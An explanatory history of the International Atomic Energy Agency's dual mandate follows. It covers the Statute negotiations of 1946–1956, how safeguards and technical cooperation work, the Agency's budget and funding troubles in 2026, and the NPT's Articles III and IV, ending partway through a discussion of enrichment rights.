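# The IAEA's founding and its dual mandate to promote and safeguard nuclear technology

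## Why was one agency created both to promote nuclear energy and to inspect it?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It came into being on 29 July 1957, when enough states had ratified its founding treaty, the Statute. Its staff help governments use nuclear science in power generation, medicine and farming. They also use records, reports and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that civilian nuclear material and plants are not used for military purposes. Writers on the Agency call these two duties its dual mandate. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article published before the Agency opened, called them its "positive" and "negative" functions and listed their combination first among the features that set the Agency apart from other international bodies.

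An agency with both roles, which nobody had set out to build in 1945, emerged after governments had failed to agree on a far more ambitious plan and while they were losing confidence in a second plan.

### One technology, two uses

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily when a neutron strikes them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and draws off the heat, while in a bomb the reaction grows uncontrolled within a tiny fraction of a second. Fissile material is material that can sustain such a reaction, chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium.

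Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and a typical weapon needs around 90, but the same kind of plant can produce both, and well over half the work of reaching 90 per cent goes into the first few per cent. Reactors also produce plutonium, because some of the uranium-238 in their fuel inevitably absorbs neutrons and turns into it. A bomb-maker cannot use this plutonium while it remains in the intensely radioactive used fuel. Reprocessing is a chemical treatment that dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into a reactor or a warhead. The Hiroshima bomb contained highly enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained plutonium.

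An inspector needs to know how much nuclear material went into a country's plants, how much came out and where it is now. Knowing only what kinds of plants the country has is of little use. Even a perfect account of the material can't rule out future misuse, since a government could keep its promises for years and then seize the stock.

### The plans of 1946

In March 1946, a US committee under Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, published a report on this problem, much of it the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee judged that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments kept running nuclear industries as they pleased. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could yield fissile material in dangerous form, license and inspect the rest, and encourage research and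 beneficial uses. The plan therefore combined promotion and control, as the IAEA later did, but unlike the IAEA, the authority would have owned or operated the dangerous plants.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a version of this plan. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the loss of the veto. He also wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, while Baruch wanted working controls before the United States gave up its bombs. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed leaving nuclear plants under national control and sending international inspectors to check them. Western delegates replied that the inspectors would miss secret plants. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018), a study based partly on newly opened IAEA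 archives, points out that these delegates were rejecting largely the same arrangement that later became the core of non-proliferation policy.

The talks had failed by the end of 1949. Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that the governments that later settled for national programmes under inspection knew the weaknesses analysts had identified in 1946, but thought an imperfect system was better than none.

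Secrecy had also failed to keep other countries from building the bomb. Congress had cut off almost all nuclear cooperation with other countries in the McMahon Act of 1946, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952. By then British and Canadian firms were also threatening to take civilian markets from American ones.

### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal to the UN General Assembly in the speech that gave the Atoms for Peace programme its name. Countries with nuclear stockpiles would give part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would store and guard the material, then distribute it for peaceful uses, above all generating electricity in regions short of power.

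The plan was also meant to slow the arms race. Nuclear material deposited in the bank could not be used for warheads, and if deposits continued long enough, neither superpower would keep enough for a knock-out blow. But this would work only if deposits exceeded new production. Fischer's 1987 article *Looking back* adds that the plan envisaged an eventual freeze on production, which the Agency would monitor.

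The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised a different objection. He told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the proposal would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed than he was. The Soviet government repeated the point in a memorandum of April 1954, arguing that generating electricity from uranium also makes weapon material, so a programme to encourage it could enlarge the world's supply of that material. The Americans replied that "ways could be found" to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of material from civilian to military use, but nobody had yet found any. Molotov was right about the physics, though he also had reason to belittle the American plan because he was pressing for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons.

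The pledges governments eventually made show that the bank had little chance of working as a disarmament measure. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and the United Kingdom 20. The United States also promised to match what others gave, which on these figures added only 70 kilograms. The Soviet share was low-enriched, so it could not be used in a bomb without further enrichment. David Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), doubts that any inducement could have persuaded Moscow to give up much of its still scarce stock. By his figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 between 1952 and 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. The bank also had no ready customers, because by 1957 uranium was plentiful and nuclear electricity at a competitive price was still years away.

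Historians disagree about whether inspection was part of the plan from the start. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the Agency until 1981, held that safeguards were implicit in Eisenhower's speech. Roehrlich stresses that Eisenhower never proposed them, and that he recommended his bank precisely because it could begin without a full system of worldwide inspection. The wording of the speech favours her view. But Fischer's reading dates back at least to 1956, when the U.S. State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* also called the need for safeguards "at least implicit", since material moved to peaceful use might otherwise return to military use. By then, American officials had their own reasons to find safeguards in the speech.

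### From a bank to a bargain

Without Soviet deposits a common bank made little sense, and during 1954 American officials turned to the idea of a clearing house, which would match countries needing material with countries able to supply it. They drafted a statute with Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Belgium, South Africa and Portugal. Several of these states were included because they had uranium mines. A draft that circulated within the group in March 1955 allowed for some inspection of the help the Agency gave but, according to the U.S. State Department, did not list inspection among the Agency's declared functions.

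On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered its 50 kilograms. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow saw opportunities for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. After it joined, the drafts again included the bank as a possibility.

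Three weeks later, some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva from 8 to 20 August for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from East and West compared work that their governments had kept secret since 1939. France published the chemistry of reprocessing, which left enrichment as the only major civilian nuclear technology still secret. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, predicted that controlled fusion would arrive within two decades. The conference persuaded many governments to begin nuclear programmes, which increased both the demand for an agency that could help them and the number of places where nuclear material might go missing.

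Directly afterwards, experts from six governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately in the same city to discuss how to prevent diversion. The Americans suggested mixing strongly radioactive tracers into nuclear fuel so that inspectors could follow it, a scheme they had hastily drafted in a hotel room. The meeting produced no technical solution, but it did produce a political formula that made inspection a condition of help. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American team, described this as a contract in which a country that asked the Agency for a kilogram of enriched uranium would, by asking, bind itself to accept supervision of that kilogram.

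The simplest explanation for the dual mandate is that the IAEA needed countries' consent to inspect them, and nuclear help was what it could offer in return. The authority Baruch proposed would have controlled dangerous plants by owning them, but the IAEA would own almost nothing and could not order any country to admit its inspectors.

### "Promotion versus control" in Washington

According to Fischer, American officials first seriously considered the conflict between the two duties while preparing for the 1956 conference that adopted the Statute. Roehrlich dates this to the exchanges with Moscow in 1954 and 1955, which she says made State Department officials see that the White House had launched Atoms for Peace without weighing the risk of spreading nuclear materials and technology. Their alarm, she writes, grew in the weeks after the Geneva talks. Fischer draws here on the official history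 of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, while Roehrlich follows the diplomats. The worry may simply have reached the Commission later, particularly as Eisenhower had consulted nobody there except its chairman before his speech.

That official history, quoted by Fischer, describes promotion and control as contradictory: "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other." Officials also could not assume that safeguards would work. The tracer idea proved impractical, and a task force estimated that monitoring one medium-sized chemical plant, presumably for reprocessing, would take 40 full-time inspectors. Without an effective system, it was doubtful whether the United States should join the Agency or support building power reactors abroad.

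John Hall, who directed the Commission's Division of International Activities, asked whether the United States should withdraw from Atoms for Peace and concluded that it should not. He argued that withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because suppliers less worried about diversion would take over the trade. He thought the United States should continue in whatever way kept the danger smallest.

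Hall was surely right that other suppliers would appear. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union all had reactor programmes, and even Norway and the Netherlands, which had no part in the wartime bomb project, had a joint reactor running in 1951. His view that other suppliers would be less careful is harder to judge. France fits his description, since it decided to supply Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology, a decision Fischer dates to the Suez crisis of late 1956. The Soviet Union fits it less well. It demanded no inspections of the countries it helped, but it did require them to return their used fuel, which contained the plutonium.

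Hall's reasoning also treated competition between suppliers as a given, although the United States was doing much to drive it. Senator John Pastore had warned that the battle for Asia would be lost if Moscow brought nuclear power there first. By the end of 1959, the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries, while the Soviet Union had reached 26 by 1968. Hall gave a reason for the United States to stay in the nuclear trade, but not for expanding it that quickly.

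### Bhabha's objections and the final text

The negotiating group grew to twelve countries when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined, and it met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The American delegates proposed much stronger provisions on safeguards, modelled on the agreements their government was signing with individual countries. Most of the group supported these provisions. India led the resistance, with some help from the Soviet Union and, on uranium, from France, which resented earlier American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb. Bhabha continued the argument at the final conference in New York.

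His first objection was to safeguards on natural uranium. He argued that they were unfair to countries that had to import uranium, because countries with their own ore could run reactors without inspectors. India had a direct interest, since it planned to use natural uranium in CIRUS, the research reactor that later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The complaint had merit, but reactors running on natural uranium make plutonium, so an exemption would have left open a way to build a bomb without an enrichment plant.

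He also opposed the rule that safeguards should extend to plutonium made from safeguarded fuel, and then to whatever that plutonium was used to produce. He said that a country that accepted help at the start of its programme would never be free of inspection. He was right, and the rule was meant to have that effect. Without it, a government could accept fuel under a promise of peaceful use, run it through a reactor and claim that the promise did not cover the plutonium.

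The sharpest dispute was over surplus plutonium. The draft let the Agency require states to deposit with it any reprocessed plutonium beyond what their reactors needed. Bhabha complained that this would put recipients of aid under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body. India wanted the right to keep such material in its own territory, subject only to accounting.

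India also demanded that the power to enforce safeguards come from each agreement with a recipient and not from the Statute, according to Wadsworth's confidential report to Dulles, *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (1956). Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, thought this would weaken the Agency's position in every later negotiation.

India made some gains. In Washington it secured a phrase confining the Agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", which left room to bargain case by case. In New York the French and Swiss delegations worked out a compromise on plutonium that kept the deposit rule but let a state reclaim its material for use in research or reactors under safeguards. Bhabha lost on natural uranium and on later generations of nuclear material, and the Statute kept its own list of safeguards powers.

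American uranium contributed to that outcome. Wadsworth told Dulles that he had refused to say how much material the United States would give, even when the Indian delegate openly challenged him to. India's reservations, he explained, meant that he needed to preserve bargaining power. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms only at the end of the New York conference, with the safeguards provisions largely intact.

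Roehrlich makes a similar but broader claim in her later book, *Inspectors for Peace* (2022). Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, summarise her as arguing that promotion and control depended on each other, because the promise of technical assistance attracted a wide membership, which later extended the reach of safeguards. In a largely admiring review, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, Reyes (2024) says the book should have given more weight to great-power politics. The bargaining of 1956 partly supports both views, because states did accept inspection in return for help, but very few governments controlled that help.

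The New York conference opened on 20 September 1956 with 82 states taking part. The United Nations provided its headquarters and services, but the conference was a meeting of the states concerned, not a UN body. Its rules required a two-thirds vote to change the twelve-nation draft, and most of the draft survived. One amendment, proposed by Thailand and, Fischer believes, inspired by the Americans, allowed any state to request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspectors. The amendment later became a legal basis for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

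Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October, and it entered into force the following July, after 26 ratifications. As Wadsworth had explained to Dulles, joining definitely committed a state only to paying a small share of the administrative budget. It did not have to supply material, put its existing nuclear agreements under the Agency's supervision or admit inspectors unless it asked the Agency for help.

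## What does the Statute require, and how do the two duties work together?

Article II of the IAEA Statute sets out both duties. The Agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy does for peace, health and prosperity worldwide. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance it has provided, requested or supervised does not further any military purpose. The *History* page on the IAEA's website traces the Agency's "dual mission" to this passage.

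Under Article II, the Agency's duty to promote atomic energy covers every peaceful use throughout the world, but its duty to control covers only assistance with some link to the Agency. A reactor that a country builds alone, or buys from another government without involving the Agency, falls outside the control duty. Where that duty applies, it covers "any military purpose", which includes powering a submarine as well as making a bomb. Neither duty is absolute, because the Agency has only to "seek" to expand peaceful uses and to prevent military use of the assistance "so far as it is able". Article II does not rank the two duties, which leaves governments on the Board of Governors to settle any conflict as it arises.

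### What a state agrees to, and when

Article III lists the Agency's functions for pursuing these aims, and most are promotional. The Agency may assist research and act as a go-between for suppliers and users (III.A.1), provide materials and equipment (III.A.2), spread scientific information (III.A.3) and encourage the training of specialists (III.A.4). III.A.5 covers safeguards, and III.A.6 covers safety standards.

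Under Article III.A.5, the Agency applies safeguards to whatever it supplies or helps to supply. It can also apply them to a deal between governments at their request, and to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. Because safeguards follow only from a request for help or inspection, membership alone does not oblige a state to accept them. India, Israel and Pakistan all belong to the Agency, have nuclear weapons and keep parts of their nuclear programmes closed to its inspectors.

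The clause on a state's own activities came from an amendment Thailand proposed in 1956. It became important in the late 1960s, when governments wanted inspectors to cover all the peaceful nuclear material in a country, including the large share that had no connection with Agency assistance. Because the clause let a state request safeguards on "any" of its activities, a state could promise in a treaty to request them for all of its activities. Latin American governments promised this in the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states did so on a much larger scale under the NPT. Without the clause, lawyers might have read the words on deals between governments broadly enough to cover these requests. If not, governments would have had to amend the Statute, which takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference of all members and then ratification by two-thirds of them.

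### From request to inspection

Article XI was meant to combine help and inspection through what the Statute calls Agency projects. A government applies for material, equipment or services and explains their intended use. The Agency may send experts to examine the proposal on site. The Board considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the applicant has enough money and trained people, whether its safety standards are adequate and whether it could get what it needs elsewhere. The Board must also share resources fairly and consider the needs of poorer regions.

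This list does not mention the risk that a project might help someone make a weapon, unless "such other matters as may be relevant" covers it. The drafters addressed that risk at the next step. Once the Board approves a project, the government must sign an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting specified safeguards.

Article XII lists the Agency's powers under such an agreement. Its staff examine the designs of reactors and other plants but may judge them only on military use, safety and whether inspectors could work there effectively. The Agency can require operators to keep records of nuclear material and call for progress reports. It also approves the method of any reprocessing. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to people who handle the material, as needed to account for that material and check that the promise of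 peaceful use is being kept. Officials of the host country may accompany them but must not delay them.

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a breach occurred, it calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The finding needs a simple majority of those voting, so no great power can block it alone. However, the Security Council decides on binding sanctions, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

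The Agency's own penalties are milder. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Losing assistance hurts only a country that still depends on it. Providing assistance therefore gives the Agency both access to a country and much of its power to punish it, and both weaken as the country needs less help.

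### Kanupp, a project that followed the plan

Kanupp, Pakistan's first nuclear power station, is an example of this procedure. Canada supplied the reactor, which stands near Karachi and ran on natural uranium. The design also used booster rods, which contain enriched uranium. In the hours after a reactor shuts down, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. Operators can insert booster rods to overcome this and restart the reactor. Pakistan asked the Agency to help it obtain the enriched uranium for these rods. In June 1968, after the Board had approved the project, Pakistan and the Agency concluded an agreement in which Pakistan promised peaceful use and accepted safeguards.

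The quantity of uranium was small, but inspectors need access to a reactor to account for the rods inside its core. Pakistan was not bound by the NPT when it gave that access. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and Pakistan has never joined it.

Kanupp was inspected both because of the Agency's help and because Canada wanted safeguards on the reactor it had sold. In October 1969 Canada, Pakistan and the Agency concluded a further agreement under the part of III.A.5 that covers deals between states. When Canada cut off fuel and spare parts at the end of 1976, Pakistan began making its own fuel, and inspections continued.

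These safeguards were item-specific, meaning they applied to a particular plant, shipment or project. They gave the Agency no right to enter the enrichment plant at Kahuta, where Pakistan later used technology it had acquired elsewhere to produce uranium for weapons.

### What happened to the plan

Few countries went through the Agency, as Pakistan did for its booster rods. Most bought reactors and fuel directly from suppliers, above all from the United States, under the cooperation agreements it was signing in the 1950s. American officials at first carried out the inspections under those agreements, but during the 1960s the Agency took over much of this work at the request of the governments concerned. Item-specific safeguards therefore spread mainly through trade between states, and much less through the Agency's own projects.

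The Agency's promotional work also went in a direction the drafters had not planned. The Statute has many provisions on uranium and plutonium but doesn't mention radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that doctors, farmers and engineers use as tracers or as sources of radiation. But according to Fischer, when the Agency began work in 1958, spreading the use of radioisotopes was the only serious promotional option open to it. It sent experts and equipment, and trained scientists from developing countries. Many members came to see this programme, now called technical cooperation, as the Agency's main benefit.

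The Agency treated most of this help as falling outside Article XI, so it did not apply safeguards to it. Governments promise to use the help only for peaceful purposes, and technical assistance agreements allow safeguards on a project "to the extent required by the Board of Governors". Going without safeguards seems reasonable for a radiotherapy machine or a campaign against insect pests, since there is no fissile material to count. A course in reactor engineering involves none either, but the people who take it may later use what they learned to work on weapons, and inspectors cannot make a country return that knowledge.

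### Who pays

Under Article XIV, members share the Agency's administrative expenses, including safeguards, through compulsory payments called assessed contributions. The scale for these payments follows the principles of the UN budget. The drafters expected countries to pay for the materials and services they received, with voluntary contributions covering part of the cost. Today voluntary contributions to a Technical Cooperation Fund pay for most technical cooperation projects.

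Developing countries used this division to strike a bargain of their own. Safeguards spending rose from about $1.3 million in 1970 to $4.8 million in 1975, and the budget needed a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where developing countries held most of the votes. Fischer writes that the Group of 77, their negotiating bloc in the United Nations, would accept more money for safeguards only if technical cooperation funds also rose. The industrialised states had little choice but to agree. They also froze the developing countries' share of the safeguards bill. Some observers saw the freeze as an admission that safeguards mattered little to poorer countries, while others saw it as fair compensation for the privileges the NPT gave the nuclear powers.

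The demand has changed little since. In April 2025 the G-77 (2025) and China asked that targets for the Technical Cooperation Fund always grow at least as fast as the regular budget. They pointed to about €59 million in unfunded projects, equal to nearly 60 per cent of the Fund's budget for that year.

The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) shows how far the Agency still separates compulsory from voluntary money. The regular budget, which comes almost entirely from assessed contributions, is €442.1 million for 2026. Capital investment accounts for €6 million of this, and the rest pays for the running costs in the table. The middle column shows running costs for which the Agency is seeking extra voluntary money.

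| 2026, € million | Regular budget | Seeking extra money | Technical cooperation projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification, chiefly safeguards | 171.4 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
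| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 436.1 | 159.4 | 129.1 |

Verification takes 39 per cent of the regular running costs, by far the largest share, and also needs voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions also pay for a good deal of promotion, including the staff who manage technical cooperation. The Agency expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation, made up of €92.1 million in core project funding, €35 million in additional donations and €2 million in payments by recipient countries. Human health accounts for €35.2 million of the total and nuclear power for €6.9 million.

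Governments set this budget at zero nominal growth, so the sum in euros stays the same while prices rise. The original proposal would have kept pace with inflation, and rejecting it took €51 million out of the plan for 2026 and 2027. The Technical Cooperation Fund's target for 2027 is €98 million. In February 2026 the G-77 (2026) and China complained that both the Fund and the regular budget were below what they thought necessary, and asked for "sufficient, assured and predictable resources".

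Even the frozen budget depends on members paying their dues. In May 2026 the EU (2026) put outstanding contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented. The EU's statement to the June Board meeting, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), reports that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board on 8 June that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid.

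nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that Grossi also warned the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The opinion article blames the United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late. Under Article XIX, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions, so a large payer can withhold a great deal of money before facing any penalty. The crisis was still unresolved when members met in Vienna in September.

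A funding shortage threatens the two duties differently. In another statement of May 2026, the EU (2026) stressed that safeguards agreements place legal obligations on the Agency, and that it must have the money to meet them. The Agency has no comparable obligation to carry out every technical cooperation project that a member proposes. This helps explain why developing countries want a rule linking the two budgets.

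### Should the functions be separate?

Those who want to split the Agency can cite an American precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed civilian nuclear power and licensed it, and critics argued that it could not strictly regulate an industry it was trying to build up. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. The same reasoning suggests that the IAEA, which promotes nuclear technology, has a motive to be lenient with countries that use it. Even if its inspectors resist that pressure, other governments may doubt them. Proposals for reform multiplied after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards.

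Fischer rejected the contrast between promotion and regulation as "fundamentally false". He pointed out that countries without nuclear weapons could no longer buy a power reactor unless they accepted safeguards, so the trade depended on inspection. Most of the Agency's promotional work had little to do with reactors, and he saw no conflict between helping to eradicate rinderpest, a cattle disease, and trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Work on nuclear power accounted for less than 2.6 per cent of the regular budget in 1996, and the Agency usually advised developing countries to prepare carefully and wait before investing.

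He also denied that concern for the nuclear industry had softened inspections. He thought governments limited them by keeping the Agency short of money and resisting intrusive inspections at home, and that reorganisation would not change that. He added that no government had ever proposed a split and that the idea came mainly from academics, campaigners and newspaper columnists. Fischer had spent much of his career at the Agency, so his assurances about its staff carry less weight than his figures, which hold up fairly well. The budget line for nuclear power in 2026 is about 2.5 per cent of regular running costs, although adding the lines for the fuel cycle and for energy planning and training brings the share to nearly 8 per cent.

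The American comparison is weakest on authority. Congress could give the new regulator power over every civilian reactor in the country, whether or not the owner wanted inspectors. The IAEA has only the powers that states grant it, and in 1956 they granted them in return for help. The NPT has since obliged most states to accept safeguards, so a separate inspectorate could probably inherit much of the Agency's access. Funding it would be harder, because its budget would need the support of governments that received no technical cooperation from it, and the G-77's record suggests that many would ask for something in return.

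A milder proposal is to narrow the Agency's scope and hand its work in medicine and farming to the UN bodies responsible for those fields. Fischer took this proposal more seriously. He noted that the organisations then being set up to police the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests had no other roles, and that governments founding the IAEA in the 1990s might have limited it to safeguards and perhaps safety. He admitted that the use of a radioactive tracer was "a rather weak hook" on which to hang a medical programme. But when the question came up in the Agency's early years, the head of the World Health Organization reportedly said that he had more urgent needs to meet in developing countries than nuclear medicine. If the IAEA had given up the work, there might have been nobody to take it over.

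Nuclear power has become more prominent in the Agency's message since Fischer wrote. In his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, Grossi links the growth of nuclear power to the fight against climate change. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that at the General Conference in September 2026 he highlighted estimates that world capacity could more than triple by 2060. Grossi also acknowledges in the foreword that the Agency already safeguards a record amount of nuclear material and that commitments to build more reactors will increase it rapidly. Each new reactor in a country under comprehensive safeguards adds to the inspectors' work, and governments have frozen the budget that pays for most of that work.

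## How did the NPT write the bargain into law, and what does the "inalienable right" cover?

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Under the IAEA Statute, governments had accepted inspection in return for particular supplies. Under the NPT, most of them accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material as part of giving up nuclear weapons. In return, they get promises of access to peaceful technology and of talks on disarmament.

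### The exchange

The treaty distinguishes the five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, from all other members. In Article I the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states "in any way" to make them. In Article II the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires these members to accept IAEA safeguards. Article IV deals with peaceful nuclear energy. In Article VI all members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

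Some of these promises are much firmer than others. A non-nuclear-weapon state must bring a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months of starting talks on it. Article VI has no timetable or list of measures, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept them out. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, traces the article to an Egyptian request in 1966 and a Mexican draft of September 1967. The superpowers adopted the duty to negotiate but dropped the draft's specific measures, which included destroying existing stocks. Sweden then got them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date", but Romania failed to win a five-year deadline for concrete steps.

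### Safeguards on a whole country

Item-specific safeguards had let inspectors into Kanupp but not Kahuta. Article III instead requires safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities within a non-nuclear-weapon state's territory or under its control. The state declares its material to the IAEA and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. These comprehensive safeguards apply to an enrichment plant whether it is home-built or imported. The clause Thailand had added to the Statute in 1956 allowed the IAEA to take on this work. A committee of IAEA members negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971.

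The NPT's safeguards were narrower than the earlier ones in one respect. The Statute rules out "any military purpose", while NPT safeguards check only that material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that a submarine's reactor was not a weapon. Under the model agreement, a state may therefore withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

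Article III took more than a year to negotiate. The Soviet Union had long resisted international inspection but now insisted on it for others. Timerbaev shows from internal papers that it did so because it wanted inspectors in West Germany. The West Germans and their neighbours preferred to rely on Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which had its own inspectors. They and the Japanese also complained that foreign inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Timerbaev suspected that these commercial complaints were partly a cover for reluctance to give up the option of building a bomb. These countries obtained a clause requiring safeguards to avoid hampering economic development. In December 1967 the United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA.

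The treaty also restricts exporters, who may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards apply to the material involved. This rule covers sales to countries outside the treaty, but it does not require the buyer to place the rest of its programme under safeguards. The main suppliers did not make that a general condition of sale until 1992 and 1993.

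### How Article IV grew

The first drafts of the treaty by the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1965, had no article on peaceful uses. The two governments jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Under pressure from non-nuclear states, they added an article on peaceful uses to their identical drafts of 24 August 1967. Its single paragraph preserved a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of information, but did not oblige anyone to supply anything.

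Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to be legally obliged to assist other countries. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries giving up their own experiments with nuclear explosives deserved a share of the scientific benefits from other countries' experiments. The next draft, in January 1968, partly met Mexico's demand by requiring states "in a position to do so" to co-operate in developing peaceful uses. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a study by an Egyptian delegate to the talks, records that Mexico also had the article split in two, to separate the right to nuclear energy from the right to take part in exchange. After the split, the words "in conformity with Articles I and II" appeared only in paragraph 1, and governments have argued about that ever since.

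Nigeria objected that a right to take part in an exchange means little if no country has to exchange anything. It proposed that members "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. Italy wanted a guaranteed supply of nuclear material and equipment. It had little coal or oil, had begun a nuclear power programme in 1957 and depended on the United States for enriched uranium. Its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had also proposed that the nuclear powers regularly transfer fissile material to the other members, an idea that recalled Eisenhower's bank. The Committee never seriously examined the proposal.

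American negotiators at first told Nigeria and Italy that the existing draft was enough. But in May 1968, when the text was before the UN General Assembly, they and the Soviet delegation accepted Nigeria's phrase and added "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange provision. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, remarked that other countries' demands in return for their signatures were getting somewhat out of control.

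The concessions had limits. Spain asked for a reference to the whole technology of reactors and fuels but did not get it. Brazil wanted non-nuclear states to be free to develop explosives for digging canals and similar work. The superpowers refused because such a device would also serve as a bomb. In Article V they promised instead to keep the devices but make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to other members at low cost, a service no state ever requested.

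### A right and a duty

Paragraph 1 of Article IV protects a state's own peaceful nuclear activities. It begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026), an article by a former State Department official, points out that these words recognise a right that states already had as sovereigns, without creating a new one or enlarging the old one. A state must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, so it cannot claim a weapons programme as an exercise of it. The paragraph does not mention Article III, but the treaty's members added it when they restated the rule at their 2000 review conference.

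Paragraph 2 concerns what states do for each other. All members must "facilitate" exchange, and those able to do so must help develop peaceful uses, with "due consideration" for the needs of developing areas. Some developing countries have argued that, because this paragraph does not mention Articles I and II, suppliers may not hold back technology on non-proliferation grounds. But that reading would require a supplier to provide help that Article I forbids. The drafting record also weighs against it. Although the American delegate told the General Assembly that the new wording was a commitment to action, Seaborg told the Senate that members would co-operate only as far as they were in a position to. In *NPT Article IV*, the American statement to the 2005 review conference, Ford (2005) drew the same conclusion from the word "possible" in "fullest possible exchange".

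A supplier may therefore refuse a particular sale. A supplier that refused all co-operation with members in good standing would struggle to show that it was facilitating anything, but the treaty doesn't specify how much co-operation is enough.

### Does the right include enrichment and reprocessing?

On the broad reading of Article IV, a member may carry out any nuclear activity for peaceful purposes, including enrichment and reprocessing, as long as the activity is under safeguards and stops short of making an explosive. *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski 2010), a collection of arguments against this reading, concedes that most foreign ministries hold it.

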